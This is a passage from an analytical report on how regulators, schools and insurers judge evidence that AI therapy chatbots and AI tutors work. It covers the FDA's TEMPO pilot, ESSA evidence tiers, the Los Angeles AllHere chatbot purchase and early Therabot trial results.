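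This is a better incentive than a subscription, which pays the maker as long as the customer keeps subscribing. But patients who start treatment at a bad moment would often have improved without it. One reason is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high score one month to be followed by a more normal one the next.

Suppose 900 people each have an average PHQ-9 score of 12 over the year, but their scores vary. In any given week, 300 are having a good spell and score 8, 300 score 12, and 300 are having a bad spell and score 16. A programme admits everyone who scores at least 15, so it takes the 300 people at 16. Three months later, the usual variation has left 100 of them at 8, 100 at 12 and 100 at 16. Their average has fallen from 16 to 12, although the programme had no effect.

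If Medicare paid for every patient who improved by at least 5 points, it would pay for 100 of the 300. (The figures and the 5-point rule are invented.) If the programme does work a little, and lowers each patient's score by a further 1 point, the average fall is 5 points and 200 patients qualify. The extra payments reflect a real benefit, which counts in favour of paying this way. But a company that reported a 5-point improvement would be claiming credit for 4 points that its patients would have gained anyway. It could also raise its income without improving the product, by enrolling more people during their worst weeks.

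A payer can tolerate this problem if it sets the price low enough to account for natural recovery. The problem is much more serious for a regulator deciding whether the product works. The FDA asks TEMPO applicants for performance goals and a statistical analysis plan, but its list does not include a comparison group. A goal could still be informative if the company based it on how similar patients do without the product. Medicare's records could help identify such patients, although they seldom contain regular PHQ-9 scores.

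The programme could solve the problem more directly by randomising when patients start. If 600 people enrol in the same month, a lottery could give half of them the product immediately and the other half ordinary ACCESS care for the first three months. This would cost little compared with a separate trial, because both groups already answer the questionnaires. It would also be research by any normal definition, which would strengthen the case for enforcing the consent and ethics rules.

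Similarly, releasing a product to many people can reveal a harm such as extra suicide attempts only if someone has a good estimate of how many attempts would have happened without it.

### Therapy by telephone

Limbic was the first company to enter TEMPO with AI-led mental health care. Its service, Unpacked, telephones Medicare patients who have clinically significant depression or anxiety. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* describes scheduled 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy with an AI voice. Patients need no app or internet connection and can use a landline. Limbic is waiving copayments, the share of the bill that patients would otherwise pay.

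The trade site MedTech Dive calls Limbic a London-based company. TEMPO is for US manufacturers, but the FDA defines that term loosely. A company qualifies if it has a legal entity in a US state and a federal tax number, and keeps its device records at a registered US facility.

A clinician remains responsible for each patient. Clinicians review progress and the content of sessions, receive safety alerts in real time and can take over when necessary. Ross Harper, Limbic's chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can support far more patients this way because the supply of clinicians limits it less. He also said that ACCESS's fairly low payment rates push companies towards this kind of technology.

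Closer supervision saves less of clinicians' time. A clinician with 30 hours a week could deliver 90 sessions of 20 minutes, review 360 sessions at five minutes each, or review 1,800 at one minute each. But a clinician who spends one minute reviewing a 20-minute conversation will mostly be relying on the automatic alerts. How closely Limbic's clinicians supervise therefore affects both the safety of the service and how its results should be interpreted. If they step in whenever a patient gets worse, the outcomes will partly reflect their work. Good results would support selling Unpacked with the same supervision, but would be weak evidence about an AI therapist that works alone.

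Harper said that Limbic submitted over 100 pages to the FDA, including nine peer-reviewed clinical studies. The company has already tested an earlier product in a randomised trial. It also cites a recent study in which patients formed a stronger therapeutic alliance, the working bond between patient and therapist, when the AI spoke than when it wrote. This is a reason to expect voice sessions to help patients, though a stronger alliance does not guarantee that their depression will improve.

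Limbic makes the software and has set up a medical group that treats patients as a Medicare provider, so its income depends on those patients' outcomes. It also gathers the data that it will one day use to apply for authorisation. The FDA's advisers wanted independent investigators to run trials of AI therapy, but TEMPO's published terms do not require them. This does not imply that Limbic will handle the data badly.

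The Denver company SonderMind joined the pilot with Limbic. SonderMind's smartphone app, according to MedTech Dive, is for adults with anxiety or depression who are also having therapy or taking medication. The company excludes people who are suicidal or have manic episodes, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder. These exclusions make the release safer. But SonderMind will find it even harder than Limbic to show a benefit without a comparison group, because any improvement in its users may well come from their other treatment.

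The other two participants so far are Dexcom, which makes glucose monitors, and Cadence, which is developing a tool for managing high blood pressure. Uncontrolled data are easier to interpret in their fields because the outcomes are physical measurements. Blood pressure still fluctuates and regresses to the mean, but a patient's hopes affect a blood sugar reading much less than they affect an answer about mood.

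### The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper

TEMPO covers a few dozen companies at most. In August 2026 the FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* raised the possibility of a similar arrangement for generative AI devices in general. The agency states that it proposes no change of policy. It asks for advice on how to judge the risk of such devices, test them before release and monitor them afterwards.

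*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) sorts software functions by two kinds of risk. The first axis measures how independently the software acts, and it has four levels: giving information without directing anyone, directing an action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting with full autonomy. The second measures how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. If Lantern showed a user that her mood drops after bad nights, it would be at the low end of the first axis. If it told her to stop seeing her therapist, it would be directing an action, with potentially serious consequences.

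A conversation can move along the first axis as it goes on. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA asks about chatbots that grow more directive over many turns. The FDA also asks whether patients face greater risks than clinicians do because they are less able to judge an answer. It treats sending too many people to emergency care as a safety problem, as well as sending too few.

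The FDA is considering a pre-release competency test modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. The maker would first run the device through benchmarks (standard sets of test cases) to check its clinical knowledge, communication and behaviour in dangerous situations, then confirm the results in a more realistic setting. The options for this second step include running the device on old patient records, having clinicians judge its answers, and "shadow deployment", in which the device runs alongside real care without affecting it. Another option is a forward-looking clinical study, but the FDA emphasises that this may not be necessary in every case.

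For therapy, this approach would change what the maker has to prove. A state licenses a human therapist after training and examinations, without requiring a randomised trial on her patients. Trials have already tested the treatment, and the licence shows that she can deliver it. By analogy, a chatbot that competently delivers cognitive behavioural therapy might not need its own trial. The weak point is the assumption that the treatment works as well when software delivers it. Part of the benefit may come from talking to a person, or from the mild embarrassment of admitting to them that one has not done the homework. A benchmark can show that a chatbot answers as a good therapist would, but not that its patients recover. Shadow deployment cannot show recovery either, because patients do not see the chatbot's answers.

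The proposal closest to provisional release is for the FDA to accept more uncertainty when it authorises a product, in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. The agency has raised this idea before. Lenz, an expert on device regulation who advises companies, writes that older FDA guidance already allowed this where questions about effectiveness remained, but that in her experience the FDA's device centre has been reluctant to do it. She also thinks the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers. If so, the FDA could relax its premarket requirements now and find that it cannot fully enforce the monitoring.

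For the proposed monitoring, Arnold & Porter lists repeated benchmarking, clinicians' review of samples and checks for declining performance. These would help the FDA notice that an update had made a chatbot worse, but not that the chatbot had never worked, because none of them compares its users with similar people who did not use it. Resolving uncertainty about benefit would require a trial after release, which would be much more expensive.

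The FDA's discussion paper also leaves companies unsure what they would have to do. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that the FDA does not say how much evidence each combination of risks would require, or which functions count as devices. Formal policy may be months or years away.

### What the public told the FDA

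The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Much of the disagreement was about which baseline to use and who should carry the remaining risk.

ATA Action, which lobbies for telemedicine, argued for a "real-world alternative" standard, under which the FDA would compare AI with the care a patient would realistically get without it (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). In rural and poor areas, that may mean waiting several months or getting no care. The standard would make early release easier to justify for those patients, but it fits TEMPO poorly because patients in TEMPO already see a clinician. The maker would still have to show that its product is better than waiting.

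In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported flexibility but resisted some of the conditions. It backed the two axes for deciding how much evidence to ask for, but not as a new device classification system. It wanted testing on specific tasks instead of a general judgement of "competency". It also objected to presuming that a product is riskier because patients use it directly, and warned that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design around the categories. The wellness line already provides some support for this warning, since a few words on a label determine whether the FDA reviews a product.

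In response to an earlier FDA request about AI devices, the trade group AdvaMed opposed universal monitoring requirements after release. It warned that "duplicative or prescriptive" new rules could undermine both safety and innovation, according to MedTech Dive. AdvaMed preferred to rely on existing quality systems and an approach that varies with risk. There is a case for that, since a device that measures tumours needs different checks from a chatbot. But a regulator that accepts less proof before release needs more afterwards, and companies that welcome the looser requirements before release but resist providing more proof afterwards are asking for lower standards overall.

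Groups that represent health care providers wanted developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Developer responsibility is more pressing when a device is released provisionally. In Limbic's service, a clinician is responsible for patients treated by an unproven device, and a developer could easily treat that clinician's signature as a substitute for evidence. Patient groups have called for broader oversight of generative AI in mental health, MedTech Dive reports.

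### Provisional schemes in Germany and England

Germany has used provisional release for health apps since 2020. Doctors can prescribe any app on an official list, and public insurers must pay for it. An app is listed permanently if its maker has proved a benefit, or provisionally if the maker supplies promising early data and a plan for a proper study by an independent institute. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service on what to use, introduced a similar idea in 2022 with its early value assessments.

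| Scheme | What the maker must show at the start | Time limit | If the proof does not arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEMPO | Adequate safety and a reasonable expectation of benefit | No general limit; each company proposes a timetable | Not specified |
| German provisional listing | Early data and an independent study plan | 12 months, with an extension of up to 12 more | The app leaves the list and insurers stop paying |
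| NICE early value assessment | Likely benefit where the health service has an unmet need | Varies by product, usually a few years | NICE can withdraw its recommendation |

The German rule sets a deadline for proof, which makes its record informative. By the end of 2024 nearly 70 apps had joined the list, only about a dozen of which had proved a benefit when they entered. Fewer than ten had since left, some because their makers failed to show a benefit and some for commercial reasons. The others had satisfied the regulator or were still within their trial period. So most of the apps that reached their deadline produced evidence the regulator accepted, usually from a randomised trial. That is a far better record than the app stores have, where only 7% of the apps in the British sample, and perhaps fewer in the Indian one, were backed by such a trial.

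Supporters of provisional release can fairly say that the deadline worked. Critics of the scheme, including the public insurers, reply that it was expensive and that the tests were often easy to pass. Insurers had spent more than €200 million on listed apps by the end of 2024, and makers could largely set their own prices for the first year. Many trials compared an app with a waitlist or ordinary care, and participants knew which group they were in. The FDA's advisers considered that design too weak for AI therapy.

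A German app that fails to prove its benefit loses its place on the list and its guaranteed payment, but its maker can still sell it to anyone willing to pay. This probably makes it easier for the regulator to remove an app from the list, because nobody has to prove that the app is dangerous. The company still faces a serious loss, since few people buy a therapy app at full price when they could get another one on prescription.

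NICE's scheme is more cautious about who may use a product. In 2023 it conditionally recommended several digital therapies for adults with depression or anxiety, to be used within the NHS's talking therapy services, where a trained practitioner supports the patient. The products also had to meet the usual regulatory and NHS requirements. They mostly deliver fixed courses of cognitive behavioural therapy, so they are a limited guide to chatbots that compose their own replies. NICE's conditional recommendations are newer than Germany's listings and run for longer, so NICE does not yet have a comparable record of final decisions.

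### The warning from accelerated approval

American drug regulators have the longest experience of letting products be sold before the proof is complete, and much of that experience is discouraging. Since 1992 the FDA has granted accelerated approval to some drugs for serious diseases based on an indirect measure, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients live longer or better. The program began during the AIDS epidemic, when many patients would have died before an ordinary trial finished.

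Confirmation has often been slow. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department found that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals still had incomplete confirmatory trials, and about a third of those 104 had trials past their planned completion dates. Medicare and Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes, had spent more than $18 billion over four years on 18 drugs with overdue trials.

In 2024 Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Scheffer Cliff examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, more than five years earlier. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, so at least nine received it without evidence of either benefit. Companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were still unresolved.

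A product may stay on sale for years even after it clearly fails a trial. The FDA approved Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, in 2011. In 2019 a large confirmatory trial found that it did not work. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing it in 2020, but the company contested the proposal, and the drug stayed on sale until April 2023. For twelve years, including four after the trial, women received injections that probably did nothing for their babies.

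The reasons would apply to a therapy chatbot too. A company already earning money from a product has little to gain from a trial that might end its sales. Patients who can already get the product are less willing to enter a study in which they may be given something else. By the time the results arrive, some patients and doctors are convinced that the product helps. Congress responded in December 2022 by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, and by speeding up the withdrawal procedure.

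TEMPO has some advantages over accelerated approval. The pilot is small, and its companies have no approval for the FDA to withdraw. The agency could in principle start enforcing the law again, though it would have to decide what happens to patients in the middle of treatment. Depression scores also respond within weeks, whereas a cancer trial may have to follow patients for years to measure survival. A confirmatory trial of Unpacked could therefore have a much earlier deadline than one for a cancer drug.

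Accelerated approval makes most sense when patients may die before the proof is ready. The case for releasing AI therapy first is weaker if a trial of a chatbot needs only a few months of follow-up, because the company could often run it before a wide release. The main delay would come from recruiting participants and paying for the study. Provisional release is easier to defend when the release itself enrols patients in a randomised comparison that would otherwise never be funded.

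## The view that schools and other buyers must demand the proof

A school district that buys an AI tutor could run a randomised comparison by holding a lottery to decide which pupils get the tutor this year, then comparing scores on the spring tests that all pupils already take. Supporters of evidence-based purchasing want schools, employers and insurers to use their ability to run such comparisons, and to refuse to pay for products whose makers cannot show a benefit. The maker bears the burden of proof, as in drug law, but each buyer sets the standard and the deadline, and a product without evidence can stay on the market.

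The approach suits education because no regulator reviews teaching software before sale, and a school board can change its purchasing rules at its next meeting. A district can also ask for evidence that fits its own pupils. If a third of them are still learning English, it can ask how the tutor performed with such children, which a national average would not show. A district that wrongly rejects a good product does limited damage because other districts can still buy it.

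State purchasing rules may also survive federal efforts to override state AI laws, even if other state rules do not. According to Bellwether's *State Education Agency Resource Guide* (2026), a set of recommendations from a US education non-profit, those efforts exempt what states themselves buy and use.

### The four ESSA tiers

American schools already share a scale for judging evidence. The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 (ESSA) defines four tiers of evidence, and the U.S. Department of Education adds criteria when it awards competitive grants. The table summarises both, based on the department's *Using Evidence to Strengthen Education Investments* (2023).

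| Tier | What the statute requires | What grant competitions add |
|---|---|---|
| 1: strong | A statistically significant benefit in at least one well-run experiment, such as a randomised trial | At least 350 people at more than one site, and no overriding harmful effect |
| 2: moderate | The same in at least one well-run quasi-experiment, which compares similar groups that were not formed by chance | The same as for tier 1 |
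| 3: promising | The same in at least one well-run correlational study that adjusts for differences between users and non-users | No minimum size |
| 4: demonstrates a rationale | Good research or a positive evaluation suggesting that the product is likely to help, and ongoing efforts to study its effects | Only a logic model informed by research |

ASSISTments, an online tool for maths homework, has been tested in the kind of study that tier 1 requires. Researchers in Maine randomly assigned 43 schools to use it or carry on as usual, and pupils in the schools that used it scored higher on a standardised test. In a 2014 study with a tier 2 design, the research organisation WestEd compared California schools that used ST Math, a visual maths programme, with similar schools that did not. Matching schools in this way cannot remove every difference between them, since schools that choose a new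 programme and use it fully may also be better run.

Tier 3 studies often compare pupils who used a product a lot with pupils who used it little. In 2022 Khan Academy published a broadly similar study of its maths practice site, covering 99 districts. Fewer than 5% of pupils used the site as recommended, and they did better by about a quarter of a standard deviation. But they were probably more motivated than their classmates, and adjusting for earlier test scores removes only part of that advantage.

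For tier 4, a company can start with a logic model, which sets out how the product is supposed to work. In an AI tutor's model, instant hints might lead to more practice, which leads to higher scores. The education software company Instructure developed one for its own assessment product, Mastery Connect, and lists it in its *Resource Center*. The company must also have efforts under way to study the effects, though in practice a plan can be enough. The North Carolina Department of Public Instruction, for example, describes tier 4 as a strong theory plus a plan to study the outcomes.

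Such a tier is useful because it lets schools spend federal money on new products, which have no results yet. But the statute sets no deadline for finishing the study and does not require a good result. A German health app with a provisional listing has at most two years to prove its benefit, whereas a school product can stay in tier 4 indefinitely. Natalia Kucirkova and Michael Levine, who research and design educational technology, called the tier "too permissive" in The Hechinger Report, partly because nobody has to check the quality of the company's logic.

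A less obvious weakness of the higher tiers is that one good result can be enough to qualify. Suppose a company runs ten separate studies of a tutor that does nothing. Each has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit by luck, so the chance that at least one does is about 22%. The studies that found no benefit would not disqualify the product unless they showed harm. The department advises schools to ask what most studies of a product found, but a school can find out only if the company published them all.

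Someone also has to check the studies. The department's What Works Clearinghouse has done much of this work, but in 2025 the Trump administration cancelled many of the department's research contracts and dismissed most of its research staff. Private reviewers also check some studies. Evidence for ESSA (2026), a website that rates school programmes, reviews its earlier ratings again whenever it updates its standards.

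### When federal money requires evidence

Under ESSA, the evidence tier a classroom product must reach, if any, depends on which federal fund pays for it. A district that spends local money faces no federal evidence requirement. The American Institutes for Research's *Every Student Succeeds Act Evidence Requirements Across Federal Programs* (2019) sets out the differences.

The strictest rule covers federal money for improving struggling schools. At least one intervention it funds must come from the top three tiers of evidence. Money for teacher training and student support has some evidence requirements, but any tier is enough, and they apply only where evidence is "reasonably available". For after-school centres, the requirement applies when officials consider it appropriate. Applicants for magnet school grants do not need evidence, but they get preference if they have it.

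A struggling school could meet even the strictest rule with a well-tested reading programme and then buy an untested AI tutor out of its ordinary budget. The less demanding rules exempt products for which evidence is hard to find, as it often is for new AI tools.

### Evidence behind widely used tools

Instructure, which makes the Canvas learning platform, and the non-profit InnovateEDU conducted the most recent large survey of the market. They used data from a browser tool to identify the 150 classroom technologies that American schools used most between August and December 2025. For each product, they searched for public research that an outside reviewer had verified as meeting an ESSA tier, and recorded the highest tier.

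Instructure's *As AI and Screen Time Scrutiny Rise* (2026) reports that 40% of the products built for education had evidence at some tier: 2% at tier 1, 5% at tier 2, 14% at tier 3 and 19% at tier 4. Tier 4 requires only a rationale, so nearly half of the products counted as having evidence had no demonstrated benefit. Among consumer technologies that schools also use, 2% had evidence at any tier.

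The 2% at tier 1 is no better than the record of mental health apps. In Zych and colleagues' British sample, 7% of apps had a randomised trial, although that figure includes trials that found no benefit, which tier 1 excludes. A company that never set out to teach has little reason to commission a study of learning, so the contrast with consumer tools is less damning than it looks, but schools use those tools in lessons anyway.

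Instructure has an interest in these results. It sells software built for education, claims tier 3 research for Canvas, and advertises "Evidence as a Service" on the page for its *2026 Evidence Report* (2026). The company may also have missed research that no outside reviewer had verified. In an earlier count, reported by K-12 Dive (2023), Instructure found that about a quarter of the most-used products met ESSA requirements. The sample may have differed, so the rise to 40% does not prove that the market has improved.

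### The Los Angeles chatbot

Los Angeles was already asking vendors for evidence when it made one of the best-known failed AI purchases in education. Education Week (2023) reported in March that large districts such as Los Angeles and Chicago were requiring vendors to provide information about their evidence during purchasing. That June, the Los Angeles school board approved a contract worth up to $6.2 million with AllHere, a small Boston company, for a chatbot called Ed.

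The district's superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, said that the chatbot, Ed, would "accelerate learning at a level never seen before", according to Education Week (2024). Ed would answer questions about grades and tests in many languages and help raise attendance. At a conference in April 2024, Carvalho told the audience that Ed was "going to fall in love with you".

The fullest account of the deal is by Keierleber and Moore (2026), in *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal*. They describe AllHere as having little or no experience with AI. Its earlier product sent text messages to struggling students. They also found that a consultant for the company, a friend of Carvalho's, had sent senior district staff a calendar invitation, dated five months before the board's vote, to a meeting about AllHere. The reporters could not confirm that the meeting took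 place, and Carvalho has said he had no role in choosing AllHere.

Carvalho launched Ed in March 2024 and announced that 55,000 students in 101 schools could use it immediately. The district later described the launch as limited to a small number of schools, each with a sample of students and parents. The Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD shelves its hyped AI chatbot to help students* (2024) reports that AllHere soon furloughed most of its employees and the district switched Ed off. By then the district had paid $3 million, according to Fortune (2026). A former AllHere manager also alleged that the company had not properly protected students' data.

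AllHere filed for bankruptcy in September 2024. Two months later, federal prosecutors charged its founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with defrauding investors of nearly $10 million. She pleaded not guilty. When Keierleber and Moore wrote in March 2026, nothing had happened in the case since a postponement the previous September. The charges concern what she told investors, so a trial would not settle whether AllHere misled the district about Ed's benefits.

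In February 2026 the FBI searched Carvalho's home and office, and in June he resigned. The investigation "appears to concern" his relations with AllHere, according to EdSource's *Hope, Sadness and Uncertainty Follow After Carvalho Resigns as LAUSD Superintendent*, but the authorities had disclosed no details. He has denied wrongdoing, and prosecutors had not charged him when Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino (2026) published *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief's Departure* later in June. District officials have said Los Angeles received the products and services it paid for. Carvalho had promised that a task force would investigate what went wrong, but it had published no findings by March.

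A stricter evidence rule might not have prevented the purchase. AllHere had yet to build Ed when the board voted, so nobody could have tested it, and the company could have met tier 4 with a plausible theory and a plan. When a product does not exist yet, the district needs protection in the contract. It could have paid for a trial in a few schools and made most of the $6.2 million depend on the results. Natalie Milman, a professor of educational technology, similarly told Peetz Stephens and colleagues that districts should try a tool with a small group before introducing it across a district.

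### Proposals for better purchasing

Bellwether has tried to turn such lessons into advice. Bellwether's *Signals of Quality in AI-Powered Ed Tech Tools* (2026) observes that buyers can consult several frameworks for checking whether an AI tool is safe, but very few for checking whether it works. In the absence of trials, vendors often offer login counts and satisfaction scores as proof of quality. Bellwether suggests five signs to look for instead:

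- a focus on learning outcomes
- protection of "productive struggle", the effort of working through a hard problem
- sound teaching methods that fit the school's own
- technical choices that improve the quality of the answers
- a business likely to survive the contract

A district can check most of these signs before anyone has run a trial, so they are useful for judging new products. A buyer can find out in an afternoon whether a tutor hands over the answer as soon as a pupil asks, and a tutor that does is unlikely to teach much. But the signs concern how a vendor designs and runs its product, and a tutor could have all five and still add nothing to what pupils learn from their teacher and textbook.

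In its guide for states, Bellwether recommends that vendors name the specific teaching problem they solve and report how they test their software. It says they should also disclose their funding and explain what will happen to pupils' data if they close. It wants states to publish lists of vetted products, form buying coalitions and keep evaluating products after purchase. For AI tools that change quickly, it favours the two lower ESSA tiers as more flexible. This makes it easier for small companies to compete, but it includes the tier that Kucirkova and Levine consider too weak. They would prefer that an independent body score each product's quality and that companies face penalties for false claims.

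Bellwether also suggests outcomes-based contracts, in which part of the price depends on results. Like Medicare's ACCESS payments, these need careful design so that they don't reward improvement that would have happened anyway. Children learn a great deal in a year without any particular product. Suppose a district pays a $30 bonus for each pupil who makes at least a typical year's progress. If "typical" means the median, half of all pupils will reach that level without the product. With 1,000 pupils, the vendor of a tutor that does nothing earns $15,000 in bonuses. If the tutor raises every pupil's progress by a tenth of the usual spread, about 540 pupils reach that level and the vendor earns $16,200, so most of the bonus doesn't depend on whether the product works.

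The district could solve this by basing payment on the difference in results between pupils who won a place in a lottery and pupils who did not. With 350 pupils divided evenly, and last year's scores to make the comparison more precise, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.2. If it instead assigned the tutor to whole schools and had only six of them, it could reliably detect only effects above about 0.6, which very few school programmes achieve. A small district would therefore need to join others, which is a strong argument for the buying coalitions.

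The Southern Regional Education Board, which works with 16 states, offers schools a checklist for buying, introducing and evaluating AI tools. Even a small district has the resources to use a checklist, but it doesn't force vendors to produce better evidence unless enough districts insist on answers to its questions.

In England, the government plans to arrange some of the testing. Schools there choose their own software, and the Department for Education's *Approaches to developing the education technology (EdTech) impact testbed* (2025) cites a poll in which 87% of teachers wanted clear proof that it works. The testbed would be a standing network of schools and colleges where researchers could study several products at once. The department's priorities are teachers' workload, pupils' learning and the inclusion of all children. A separate pilot, the EdTech Evidence Board, is testing ways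 to assess the evidence for a small number of products.

The department has not yet had to choose between speed and rigour. The scoping study describes a "test and learn" model with short classroom trials, which give developers and schools quick feedback but weaker evidence of impact. It also describes an "evidence hub", which uses randomised trials and similar methods and costs more. Either model would move some of the burden of proof from companies to taxpayers. That may be worthwhile, because thousands of schools can use the results of one public trial, but the government would then have to decide which companies' products deserve a free test.

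England also has product safety standards for generative AI in schools. They cover matters such as filtering, privacy and security, and since early 2026 they have addressed the risk that pupils will let the software do their thinking. They do not require a maker to show that pupils who use its product learn more.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act classes some educational software as high-risk, which might seem to fill this gap. The category covers AI that decides who gets into a school or course, assesses what level of education someone should receive, or watches for cheating in tests. It also covers AI that evaluates learning outcomes, including when the results steer a pupil's learning. An AI tutor that marks answers and uses the marks to choose the next lesson could therefore be high-risk, while a chatbot that only explains fractions on request might not be.

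The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep technical records, allow human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Accuracy here means that the system does its own task correctly. A tutor that marks 98% of algebra answers correctly may be accurate enough, even if its users learn no more algebra than pupils with a textbook. The law is meant to protect pupils from unfair or unsafe decisions and does not require proof of learning gains.

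A 2026 EU amendment also postponed companies' duties for high-risk uses of AI in education from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, the new date is 2 August 2028. European schools that want evidence of benefit will have to ask for it themselves, even after the duties take effect.

### What limits schools as buyers

Many American school districts do not demand proof. CoSN, an association of school technology leaders, surveyed the technology heads of 607 districts early in the year for its *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026). Only 41% required vendors to provide information about evidence-based design, and 31% required nothing on that or any of the four other quality measures, which included safety. One respondent complained that in some cases "a supervisor or director purchased a technology and did not do any research". The share of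 districts that scrutinize the evidence seriously is probably no higher than 41%, because a district can require information without reading it closely or rejecting any vendor because of it.

Lack of staff is part of the explanation. In the same survey, 58% said they had too few people to support teaching technology. Of the five measures, evidence was also the hardest for respondents to achieve, with 28% calling it difficult. Yet most did not want the state to take over the job. For AI tools that students learn with, 65% wanted non-binding guidance from their state, 18% wanted a list of approved options and only 5% wanted formal requirements. Some feared that the state would impose duties without paying for them.

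The share of technology leaders who saw potential for AI to improve student tutoring rose from 7% in 2025 to 46% in 2026. Trials of AI tutors have produced some encouraging results, but a year is a short time to gather evidence that would justify such a large increase.

Districts may be relying on sales demonstrations, recommendations from other districts, price and familiar brands instead of evidence. The Gates Foundation's *Buying blind* describes purchasing this way, but it is a research proposal and offers the description as a starting point. If the description is right, a district that copies its neighbour may be copying a decision that was not based on results.

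Each district also has a weak incentive to demand better evidence. The United States has about 13,000 school districts, and one that pays for a good trial bears the whole cost while the others can use the results free. A vendor whose product fails the trial can still sell to districts that don't ask for evidence. This weakens the claim that buyers can discipline a market without closing it, because their demands matter only if enough buyers demand the same thing.

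Companies that supply evidence usually pay for the research. In 2020, Rebecca Wolf and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University compared studies that the What Works Clearinghouse had reviewed, and found substantially larger effects in those that developers had conducted or commissioned than in independent ones. The team found evidence that better products don't fully explain the difference. A company can also choose a favourable test or leave a disappointing study unpublished. A buyer can reduce the problem by asking for a list of every study the company has started.

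Even an honest study can go out of date. Bellwether warns that a vendor may replace the model behind its tutor halfway through a contract, and the evidence definitions in ESSA set no expiry date. Districts could require notice of major changes and a right to end the contract if results get worse, but they would need to measure results regularly to know whether they had.

Size does not always give a buyer power. The Los Angeles school district has close to 400,000 students. *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026) reports that in September 2026 it began blocking all generative AI tools on students' school laptops and tablets. Two months later, according to *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?* (Yu, 2026), the district was reviewing an announcement from Google that schools could not use its search engine unless they opted in to AI. A district can easily refuse a small company's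 tutor, but giving up a search engine that teachers use every day is much harder. Google can make a district choose between accepting AI and losing the search engine, and it does not first have to prove that its AI helps pupils learn.

Pupils have the least power. An adult can delete a useless wellness app, but a twelve-year-old has to use whatever the school has bought, and loses lesson time if it does not work. The person who signs the contract does not have to use the software in lessons. Parents can apply pressure. In Los Angeles, a parent and teacher group called for an audit of the district's technology contracts, complaining that they lacked independent research. The school board voted in April 2026 to limit classroom screen time. Such limits can protect pupils from bad software, but they also restrict any software that works unless they distinguish between products.

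### Insurers that can refuse to pay

Health insurers are in a stronger position. A few large ones cover much of the US population, they employ people to assess treatments, and they can see from their records whether patients later needed other care. They can also share the cost of judging a product by relying on the Peterson Health Technology Institute, a non-profit run by Caroline Pearson. In March 2024 the institute reviewed digital programmes for managing diabetes and concluded that most improved blood sugar too little to justify their cost. Some of the companies disputed the finding. Insurers that accept the institute's conclusion can stop paying for a product, though the institute itself cannot take it off the market.

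That threat can be serious. Pear Therapeutics, which sold the addiction app reSET, had FDA authorisation and evidence from randomised trials, but it filed for bankruptcy in 2023. Its chief executive blamed insurers' power to deny payment for treatments that work. An insurer's refusal is weak evidence that a product is useless, because insurers also want to save money. Members often change plans, so an insurer that pays for a treatment this year may not benefit from their better health later.

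Public insurers can tie payment to a regulator's decision. Since 2025, Medicare has had billing codes that let clinicians charge for supplying certain digital mental health treatments, but only those the FDA has cleared or authorised. This gives companies a financial reason to seek FDA review instead of marketing their products for general wellness. It also means Medicare relies on the FDA's standard of proof, so Rejoyn can qualify even though its trial missed its main endpoint. An insurer that wants stronger evidence than the FDA required has to make its own assessment.

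Insurers have no such influence over products that people pay for themselves or get for free. People don't file claims for a wellness app that costs a few dollars a month, or for a free chatbot they talk to about depression. Employers can refuse to offer an untested chatbot as a benefit, but their staff can still download one themselves.

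## What trials of AI therapy have shown

Makers of AI therapy can supply proof of its benefits only if trials are affordable, and trials are worth running only if the results could change someone's mind. Trials published since March 2025 help show whether both conditions are met. In most of them, people who used a chatbot for a few weeks became less depressed than people who got nothing. The advantage shrank or disappeared when the comparison group also got something useful to do.

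### Trials against a waitlist

The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College had been developing since 2019. According to C4TBH, the website of a Dartmouth research centre, the team recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waitlist. The app prompted users daily for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four. They used it for about six hours on average. Dartmouth paid for the study.

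Dartmouth's announcement, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety. Part of that improvement would have happened without the chatbot. According to the trial's paper in NEJM AI, users with depression improved by 7.9 points on the PHQ-9 over eight weeks, while people on the waitlist improved by 4.2. The difference of 3.7 points is a worthwhile benefit, but it is less than half of the improvement the college announced.

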